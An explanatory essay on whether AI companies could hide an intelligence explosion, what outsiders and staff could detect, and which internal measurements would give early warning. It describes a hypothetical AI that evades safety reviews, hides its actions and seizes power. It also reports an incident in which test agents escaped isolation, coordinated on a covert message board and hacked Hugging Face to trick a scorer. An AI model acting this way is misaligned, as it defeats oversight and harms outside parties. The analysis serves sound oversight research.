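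The same commitments make it hard to hide a jump for long. A company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep selling products and reassuring investors. It could do both with weaker models, but probably only for a while. The essay suggests that a company could also offer its best models to a few clients in fields where clever work pays extremely well, such as quantitative trading. Those clients would see how good the models were, but the company could avoid that by trading on its own account instead.

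A company might also need customers to train its AI. AI Futures Project accepts that secrecy could fail if AI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, but doesn't expect this. At least one company, the startup Safe Superintelligence, plans to do without customers until it has built a safe superintelligence. It has said this will be its only product, and Stix and colleagues infer that any AI it builds along the way will stay inside the company.

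Data centres are much too large to hide, but outsiders can't tell from the buildings what the chips are doing. Companies would have built most of them before an explosion began, and a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one serving chatbot users.

Close competition is probably the strongest obstacle to secrecy at present. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to measure how much more AI company employees know than a well-connected outsider. Buck guesses that a job at a leading company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and employees gave similar answers. The advantage is this small partly because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. Rumours also spread between companies, and Buck often hears the best gossip about one company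 from friends at another.

Even so, companies have kept important discoveries to themselves. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the training method. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text before DeepMind published one.

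These were single discoveries, and competitors soon caught up. During an explosion, a company might make many such discoveries in a row and pull so far ahead that it no longer had to release anything to stay competitive. Buck and Anders expect releases to slow down and gossip to dwindle then. Competition therefore protects the public best before an explosion and may stop doing so once one company has a clear lead. One reader of the essay saw an advantage in this, because governments would have only one or two companies to watch.

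### Where an undetected acceleration could lead

Stix and colleagues describe two ways a hidden acceleration could end in disaster. People could lose control of the AI, or a few people could use it to gain too much power.

Both begin with an AI system that is supposed to triple the rate at which a company's algorithms improve. Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, and that the system raises this to nine times, so a year's worth of progress takes six months. But two ordinary years would also bring a ninefold improvement (3 × 3), so the rate has only doubled. If it had tripled, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient in a year, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months.

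With either figure, progress is faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Stix and colleagues expect each new system to speed up work on the next, but they base this on other researchers' models, including Eth and Davidson's. They give their own argument that outsiders would miss the acceleration, since outsiders would see no surge in construction or hardware orders and couldn't test the model. The argument is convincing about those two signs, but it doesn't rule out leaks or other evidence.

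In the loss-of-control scenario, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more compute and freedom. The system finds that it gets more done by working around the safety reviews and legal checks that slow it down. Because training rewards success, it also rewards this behaviour. The system begins to hide what it is doing, and by the time anyone notices, it has so much access to data centres and to its own successors that people may be unable to take back control.

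Stix and colleagues argue that a system rewarded for taking shortcuts could develop a habit of evading rules. They cite some evidence from tests in which models had already deceived people in pursuit of their own goals, though not very competently. They assume that nobody finds a reliable way to prevent such behaviour in time, and that the company's monitoring fails for long enough to let the system gather power.

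The loss-of-control scenario fits badly with the argument for a small secret team. The team can stay small because the company can watch and control its AI workers, but in this scenario the AI wins because the company can't. Secrecy would still make losing control more likely. AI Futures Project expects that only a few dozen people on a secret project would be responsible for checking whether its newest AI could be trusted. It estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

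In the other scenario, the AI does what its owners want. A company with millions of AI workers outcompetes businesses staffed by humans in almost any industry it enters, faster than regulators can respond. It acquires abilities in hacking and intelligence analysis that only states used to have. In the worst case, an executive and a few trusted researchers use these abilities to overthrow an elected government.

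The best-supported part of this scenario is that AI could remove a safeguard against coups. A coup normally needs many people, any of whom can refuse or warn others, and AI could do much of their work. But the scenario also assumes that AI has become better than top human experts at political persuasion, military command and hacking, and that nobody else has AI good enough to stop the plotters. The danger would be greatest if the armed forces depended on AI that the plotters controlled. Stix and colleagues present all this as hypothetical and acknowledge that they found little public evidence about how companies use AI internally.

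### The fact is public, but the extent is not

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues expected AI companies to share less as competition increased, but the leading companies have since published much more about automating their own research. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing early signs of AI speeding up AI research. A month later, the company released internal data on this for the first time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI followed in September and published a second, broader set of measurements on 18 November. Its September figures even showed how new security rules had moved computing from one group of models to others.

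The news has also spread well beyond specialists, so a company could hardly keep the existence of AI-driven acceleration secret now. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) covered two such disclosures in one week of September for local television stations. In November, the same stations' network reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

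The companies have their own reasons for this openness. Anthropic published its data while calling for the option of a verifiable global pause. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown when the company published its September figures. Anyone who asks governments and competitors to act needs evidence that action is needed. Reports of fast progress can also please investors. An OpenAI employee who worked on the figures warned that self-improvement "by default" would "only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs", and asked other companies to publish their own figures.

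Outsiders still can't see how fast the research is going or why. METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence, so Cotra tried to estimate from outside how much AI was speeding up the company's researchers. If better software has doubled the overall pace of progress, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before, because compute also contributes to progress. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally to software progress, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

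Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, so the estimate may be close. But it depends on several assumptions that only the company could check against its own records. An outsider who changed one or two of them could reasonably conclude that the researchers were working four times as fast, and would then make a very different forecast for the next year.

Partial secrecy of this kind is much more likely than a fully hidden explosion, because it is easy and requires no conspiracy. A company can publish true figures on code and agent use while withholding its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be more useful to both competitors and the public. OpenAI says it plans to stay transparent but will balance this against security and the protection of proprietary information. In an explosion, almost everything important would be either security-sensitive or proprietary.

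Regular reports could also come too late. OpenAI's two sets of figures appeared 73 days apart. If research became ten times as fast, two years of progress at today's pace could happen in that time.

The recent disclosures are good evidence that the leading companies are not trying to hide automation now. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do once it was far ahead and no longer needed rivals to slow down or investors to pay for more chips. AI Futures Project wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and companies to commit to publishing their best internal test results once their AI reaches certain scores. Such promises are easiest to get while several companies are nearly level and none knows which of them would gain most from breaking its promise.

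## What outsiders could notice

A promise of openness is easy to break if nobody outside the company can tell. People without access to its research would have to infer an intelligence explosion from what the company builds, spends, sells and publishes, or from accidents and the behaviour of its staff. None of these signs measures the pace of AI research directly, and each has ordinary causes as well:

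| Sign | What it could show | When outsiders would see it | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres | How much compute a company will have | Months or years before a jump | Growing demand from customers |
| Compute spending that outgrows sales | Chips moving from customers to research | One to four months late | More expensive chips, price cuts |
| Larger gains between releases | Faster progress inside the company | At least three months late | A long gap between releases, a good new method |
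| Falling prices for the same ability | More efficient software | At the next price cut | Price wars, cheaper chips |
| Bursts of scientific results | An unreleased model with new abilities | Weeks or months late | A big one-off effort, results saved up |
| Open models falling further behind | A leader pulling away | About seven months late | Rivals short of chips, fewer open releases |
| Accidents | What an internal model can do | Days to months late | Weak security around an ordinary model |
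| Resignations and warnings | Almost anything | At any time, or never | Disputes over products, people or policy |

### Buildings, power and chips

A large data centre is easy to find in satellite images, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it can hold. Electricity use shows how busy those chips are, but not whether they are serving customers or doing research.

Construction also happens too early to show that a software intelligence explosion has begun, because the explosion would run on existing chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for $417 billion of compute starting in 2026 and 2027, and for another $125 billion to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Outsiders couldn't tell from these contracts whether the company expected more customers or more automated AI researchers.

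Satellite photos often don't show whose work a data center is doing. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its software decides which jobs run on which supplier's chips. The suppliers can see more than satellite photos show, and Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, might "gain insight" into its compute needs. These three companies could be among the first outsiders to notice a change, but they have invested in Anthropic and have little reason to announce what they see.

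A more promising idea is to compare a company's total compute with what its public services need:

compute left over = total compute − (tokens served to customers × compute per token)

If the compute left over after serving customers grew quickly, the company would probably be moving chips into research. Outsiders can estimate total compute from buildings and contracts, but the number of tokens customers use and the compute per token are much harder to find. Sales help a little with the first, since MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens. If such sales were $10 billion in a quarter, customers would be using about 11 trillion tokens a day at an average price of $10 per million tokens, or 22 trillion at $5. The compute per token depends on the size of the model, and it falls whenever the company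 finds a more efficient way to run it.

Errors of this size can swamp the result. Suppose a company could generate 40 trillion tokens a day, and outsiders estimate that its customers use 20 trillion. If that estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the company could have anywhere from zero to 30 trillion tokens a day left over.

Even an exact remainder would need careful interpretation, because research normally takes a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so about 60% of that spending went to research. The company could also move its research compute from human teams to automated researchers without changing the remainder.

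### What the accounts reveal

Anthropic now publishes its accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. They show how its compute costs have moved against its sales in 2026:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
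| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The first row is the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures. The last compute figure is revenue divided by the ratio reported by Sacra, a company-profile site.

Anthropic's compute spending rose about 77% between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose 47%. A company that was quietly moving chips from customers to research would show this pattern, but Anthropic has an ordinary explanation. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under long contracts. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion. Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600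 million. If the short-term compute cost about 40% more than the rest, these two causes would explain the whole fall in the ratio of revenue to compute spending.

The totals don't show how much compute went to research. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, customers would have used $10.2 billion of compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen. Research took a little under a third of the compute if that cost fell to 40 cents, and about two-thirds if it fell to 20 cents. A company could therefore double the share of its chips used for research without outsiders being able to tell from these totals.

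To improve their estimates of r, the returns to research effort, Chan and colleagues would need an even finer breakdown of how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

Company accounts are also published late. Anthropic released its third-quarter results 33 days after the quarter ended, so a change at the start of July would have become public four months later.

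A company that needed new money might have to explain itself sooner, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, even with no sales, although its long-term compute contracts would require additional spending.

A filing is more useful as a guide to what a company intends. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also shows how easily readers can suspect a cover-up. The first version of the filing, in late October, left out third-quarter results, and some people thought Anthropic was hiding bad ones. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare the results to the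 required standard. The company published them a week later.

### Releases, prices and proofs

Larger gains between public models would be a more direct sign of faster progress, provided that outsiders measure the gain per month. If one model scores 10 points higher than the last after five months, and the next adds another 10 points after two and a half months, the pace has doubled even though the two gains are equal. A 20-point gain after ten months would look more impressive than either, but its pace would be the same 2 points per month as the first model's.

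A single large gain could also come from a new training method or an unusually big training run, so outsiders would want to see several in a row. If the company released a model every four months, three releases would take a year, and a software intelligence explosion could be over by then. If it sold only smaller models distilled from its best one, the gains in those models might never show how fast the best one was improving.

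Prices are harder to interpret. The cost of a given level of performance was already falling so fast that only an extraordinary drop would stand out. Prices also fall when companies compete for customers, and Nolan suggests that competition from cheaper rivals may explain Anthropic's recent cuts.

Profit margins can help show whether a company cut prices because its software became more efficient or because of competition. A company whose software had suddenly become much more efficient could cut its prices and keep its margin. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, which looks more like competition and expensive compute. But a company could leave its prices unchanged and keep the savings, so outsiders would see no price cut.

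The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 were more informative, because outsiders could check them without access to the models. They showed that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models that were very good at mathematics. Outsiders learned this fairly late, since OpenAI's large batch of proofs came out in October, weeks after an internal model had solved important open problems in August.

A burst of mathematical results doesn't have to mean that AI research has sped up. A company can save up results and publish them together, or spend an unusual amount of compute on mathematics for a month. Chan and colleagues also think that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. A run of discoveries in fields with slow experiments would be better evidence of a broad jump, but it would appear later because the experiments take time.

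### How far behind the open models are

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding by Edwards and Emberson that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't hide what the model can do. If the lag grew, a leading company might be pulling away from everyone else.

Because of how researchers measure it, the lag between open and closed models would start to grow only months after an acceleration began. A lag of four months means that today's open models match the best closed models of four months ago. Suppose public closed models suddenly begin to improve ten times as fast, while open ones keep their old pace. For the next four months, the open models would still be catching up with closed models from before the change, so the measured lag would stay at four months. By then the closed models would be 40 months of ordinary progress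 ahead. If the leading company also releases its models three months after finishing them, the lag would start to grow only seven months after the acceleration began inside the company.

Comparing the scores of open and closed models on the same date would reveal the change sooner. But open models might also fall behind because their developers ran short of chips, or because some of them stopped publishing their best work. If all the closed companies pulled away from the open models together, a shared cause such as more compute would be likely. It would be more worrying if a single company pulled away from all the others. However, a company that stopped releasing its best models could pull far ahead without changing these comparisons.

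### An accident that exposed an internal model

In July 2026 an accident drew public attention to an OpenAI model that the company had not meant to release. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym and weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

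On 12 May, during training, an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note in a system that stores software packages. Agents that were supposed to work alone turned this system into a message board and used it to reach the internet. On 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new board. Over the next few days they found login credentials for Hugging Face on the internet and used them, along with previously unknown security flaws, to run their own code on its servers.

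METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two firms identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the test answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

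Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

Until METR's review in late August, people believed that only one or two agents were involved in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI first publicly described the message board on 5 August, 12 weeks after the first note. One of its teams had seen an agent using the board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't realise what this meant. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of the incident.

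The accident revealed a good deal about the internal model's hacking skills and showed that OpenAI gave some agents far more tokens for reasoning than its customers could buy. But it was poor evidence of a hidden jump, because strong agents and weak isolation are enough to cause such an accident at any pace of research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

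Outsiders would learn even less from a lack of accidents, because OpenAI has since isolated its test systems better and now monitors its agents more closely. A much more capable model could work there without outsiders noticing.

### Warnings from staff

Employees know things that outsiders can't learn from a company's buildings or finances, but outsiders often can't tell why an employee has left. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

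OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. It also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

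In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

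Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without the evidence, and both could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing honest safety work. The dispute was about monitoring and outside evaluators, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding a jump. Its effect on other employees may matter more. The three said colleagues had become afraid to speak up, and people who fear for their jobs will tell outsiders less, whichever side is right.

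Earlier cases are no easier to interpret. OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, following an internal power struggle (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) he suspected that a series of safety resignations reflected a belief he shared, that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. More than two years later, it is still hard to say whether he was right, because "fairly close" could mean two years or ten.

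Many alarms are not about the pace of research. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* lists a researcher who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and an executive who lost her job after opposing AI erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a colleague, which she denied. Only the third, an engineer who wrote about feeling an "existential threat" from AI, was worried about how powerful it was becoming.

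Frequent alarms make each new one less convincing. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a jump. If an employee would raise the alarm in 80% of the cases where a jump was hidden and 20% of the cases where nothing was, an alarm raises the chance to only 17%. If the employee instead produces detailed records that would surface in 40% of the real cases and 1% of the others, the chance rises from 5% to 68%. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that is hard to produce by mistake counts for much more than a sincere person's strong warning.

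The best evidence would be a series of dated measurements, made the same way each time, that showed research getting faster. Logs of agents completing whole research projects without help and a large body of internal messages about the change would also be useful. A single impressive result would show what the AI could do, but not how quickly it was improving. Since anyone can forge documents, a second employee or an outside evaluator would have to confirm them independently. An employee could also support their claims by predicting something the public would soon see, such as the next model's score, although the company might then delay the release.

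Most of this evidence is confidential, and employees who copy it could be fired for the reason OpenAI gave in October. Legal protection for whistleblowers would reduce that risk. It would also help employees to decide in advance what would justify raising an alarm and who could check their evidence, because an explosion might leave them only a few months to act.

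## Which internal measurements would give early warning

People inside an AI company could see a jump coming months before outsiders if the company measured something that changes early. A good indicator also has to be hard to manipulate, and outsiders have to be able to check what it means.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure by all of these criteria. At Anthropic it had passed 80% by May 2026, so it has little room left to rise, however fast research goes. Engineers can raise it by letting AI write more code than a job requires. It also doesn't show what caused progress. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, pointed out that the Anthropic report with this figure doesn't break down how much recent progress came from AI improving AI, rather than from more compute, data and human research.

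### Fourteen candidates

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 indicators in March, six months before Alan Chan's paper with a larger group on intelligence explosions. The table sorts them by what they track:

| What they track | Indicators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI's scores on research tasks; AI alone against people and mixed teams; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and the spread in their performance | One remaining human task can hold everything back |
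| Pace of progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Doesn't show what caused the fall |
| Division of spending | Compute by type of use; compute as a share of the research budget | Prices and investors also affect it |
| Human oversight | Planted sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; AI's part in major decisions; defects in AI's work; real attempts to subvert research; lists of what AI may do without approval | Problems that nobody detects don't count |

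Many of these measurements would change late because they record automation that has already happened, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues admit. Scores on research tasks can rise earlier, since a model may be able to do a job before the company trusts it to. But most of the tests cover software engineering, and they soon become too easy for models.

A more revealing test gives the same tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to people working with AI. If the mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. Once AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, the need for human input is probably no longer one of the limits on the feedback loop. Such tests are expensive, and the results depend on which tasks the company picks and how the people and the AI divide the work.

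A shrinking research staff would probably be a late sign of automation. As long as people have to do part of the work, better AI makes each of them more productive, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

A company would also get a clearer warning by tracking the share of research work still left to people than by tracking the share done by AI. If AI's share rose from 95% to 99%, a chart of it would show a rise of only four points, but the share left to people would fall by four-fifths. By Amdahl's law, automating that extra 4% would raise the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold.

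The most direct measure of the pace of progress is how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed score. This can mislead, because the compute needed to score 50% on a test might keep falling while no model scores above 75%. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic now publish, has no such ceiling, but it doesn't measure progress from later training.

Spending could give an earlier sign, because compute should make up more of the research budget as AI takes over work from paid staff. A bigger training run also raises compute's share, so the company has to separate the compute that runs its internal agents from the compute for training and experiments. If internal agents' use of compute grows faster than customers' use, the company is probably automating its research and not just getting bigger. Use by internal agents can grow very quickly, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. But a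 breakdown of compute is among the things companies least want to publish, because it would show competitors how much compute they have and how well they use it.

The oversight indicators show whether people would notice if something went wrong, though they don't measure speed. They work best in combination. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while its work contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

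The list of what AI may do without approval should change before AI's behaviour does, an advantage that Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't stress. For example, a company would normally give agents permission to start large training runs before they started any. However, managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also showed that agents don't always stay within formal limits.

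### What Anthropic measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute.

The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists. At level 3, it collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

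Anthropic built a much longer list. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories in several tiers of detail, with 378 in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the level.

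By this count, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February, 1% in March and 26% in August. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it collaborated on or led more than 90%, so nearly two-thirds of the work was one level below "leads". If the models became somewhat more reliable at what they already do, the share Claude leads could therefore rise substantially without any new kind of ability.

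This is a much better indicator than the share of code, because it covers the whole research process and can still rise. Its main weakness is that Claude models grade the work of Claude models. If they all tend to overrate AI's contribution, using separate graders won't correct the error. Outsiders could check for this by having people grade a random sample of the tasks. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that a list based on human work could miss progress that AI makes in other ways.

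Like the share of code, the index doesn't measure how fast research is going, because it includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also points out that "leads" doesn't mean the person in charge understands the result. A supervisor can approve code because it passes its tests, without understanding it.

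Anthropic measures oversight by counting what its monitoring systems catch. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

A count of more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so it isn't evidence that the agents are safe or that they are dangerous. If the monitor catches half of all dangerous actions, about 20,000 more got through, and if it catches a tenth, about 180,000 did. To estimate the share it catches, a company could tell some agents to attempt sabotage in a copy of its research environment and count how many attempts the monitor blocks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include this test in their list, though it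 wouldn't show how often agents misbehave when nobody has asked them to.

In the week from 13 to 20 July, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety research. Within research done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and because safety research often takes less compute than training a leading model. Compute is worth measuring because it is, in Anthropic's words, "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the safety share is a better measure of the company's priorities than of its speed, because it would stay the same if the company doubled the compute for both safety and capability research.

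IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards all three measurements as prototypes, and that companies would need common methods and independent checks before anyone could compare them.

### Why asking the staff isn't enough

The simplest way to measure a speed-up is to ask researchers how much faster they work with AI. In 2025, METR tested how reliable such answers are. In *Measuring the impact of early-2025 AI on experienced open-source developer productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues gave 16 programmers a total of 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

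AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much they help today. But it still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether the tools help or hinder their own work, even after they have finished it.

METR reported in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) that it had trouble repeating the experiment because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they might have had to do without it. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to be faster with AI, but METR considered the new data unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit. The withheld tasks may well have been those where AI helped most, so a fair comparison becomes harder as AI gets more useful.

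Similar problems affect surveys inside AI companies. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the company's models was very low, but only because of other evidence. It asked for better surveys and more indicators that would change early.

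The bias could also go the other way. People get used to their tools and expect more of them, and researchers may stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. If the bias stayed constant, a survey could still reveal a trend. If the average answer rose from twice as fast to four times as fast, that would suggest a real change even if both numbers were too high. But nobody knows whether the bias is constant, so a survey is useful alongside other measurements but is a poor basis for drastic action.

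### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that treat a model's ability to do AI research as a danger in itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare the versions in force in March 2026, and these define the danger quite differently.

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI actually compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that could significantly accelerate AI development, whether or not they have done so yet.

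Google DeepMind's wording could therefore give the earliest warning, but "significantly" leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI's wording is not much easier to apply, because its agents do a lot of work but very little planning, and it is debatable whether that equals a mid-career engineer. Anthropic's threshold includes a number, but one that is hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too imprecise to show whether it has passed 2.

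The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. Anthropic treats its threshold as an early warning. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a high level of security, and OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at the High level. Security protects a model from theft but doesn't slow the research the model is doing.

OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which the company promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by sustaining for several months a pace at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is a much stronger commitment, but the second test would be met only after an explosion was under way, since three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress.

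The newer measurements come closer to tracking automation as it happens, but no action is tied to them. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what values would trigger limits. For example, nobody has said what should happen if the share of research that Claude leads reaches 50%.

### How often a company would have to report

Even a perfect indicator is useless if people see it too late. In the 17-month example based on historical estimates of r, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about half a month. The last three months contain nearly four doublings. Four full doublings would be a 16-fold change, and the exact figure is about 14-fold. The table shows how much software would improve between two reports:

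| Time between reports | Improvement in the first interval | Improvement in the last interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 14-fold |
| 1 month | 1.15-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1 week | 1.03-fold | 1.4-fold |

Quarterly reports would be frequent enough at the start of the example but nearly useless by the end. Collecting and publishing the data also takes time. Anthropic's compute figures for mid-July came out on 17 September, almost two months later. With that delay, a report near the end of the example would describe software about a seventh as efficient as the company's latest.

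One solution is to tie reports to progress instead of the calendar. If the company reported every time its software became twice as efficient, it would publish nine reports in the 17 months. The first would come after four and a half months, and the last two would be about two weeks apart. Since the company would judge when a doubling had happened, it would make sense to also require a report at least every three months.

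Reporting more often also has a drawback, because the noise in a benchmark score can be larger than a week's progress. Some indicators suit short intervals better than others. A company can measure its agents' compute use daily, while a trial comparing AI with human researchers may take months.

People would then need time to respond. Suppose a government wants to act before software progress becomes ten times as fast, which happens around month 17. The alarm has to go off when progress is about four times as fast as at the start if acting takes three months, or 2.4 times as fast if it takes six. Two more months for measurement would lower the six-month threshold to 1.9 times. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is therefore about right for a six-month response, although it applies to all AI progress and not just software.

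The argument for automatic triggers is that if a company and a government agree in advance on what will happen when a measurement reaches a certain value, they won't have to spend months deciding then. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and compute to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

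A trigger could depend on whether people understand the research, rather than on its speed. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", a kind of oral exam in which the people responsible for a piece of research must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. This would be hard to game, because the easiest way to pass is to understand the work. It would also automatically slow research whenever AI produced more than people could follow. But an audit covers only a sample, and a company could pass while its research was accelerating, as long as its staff kept up.

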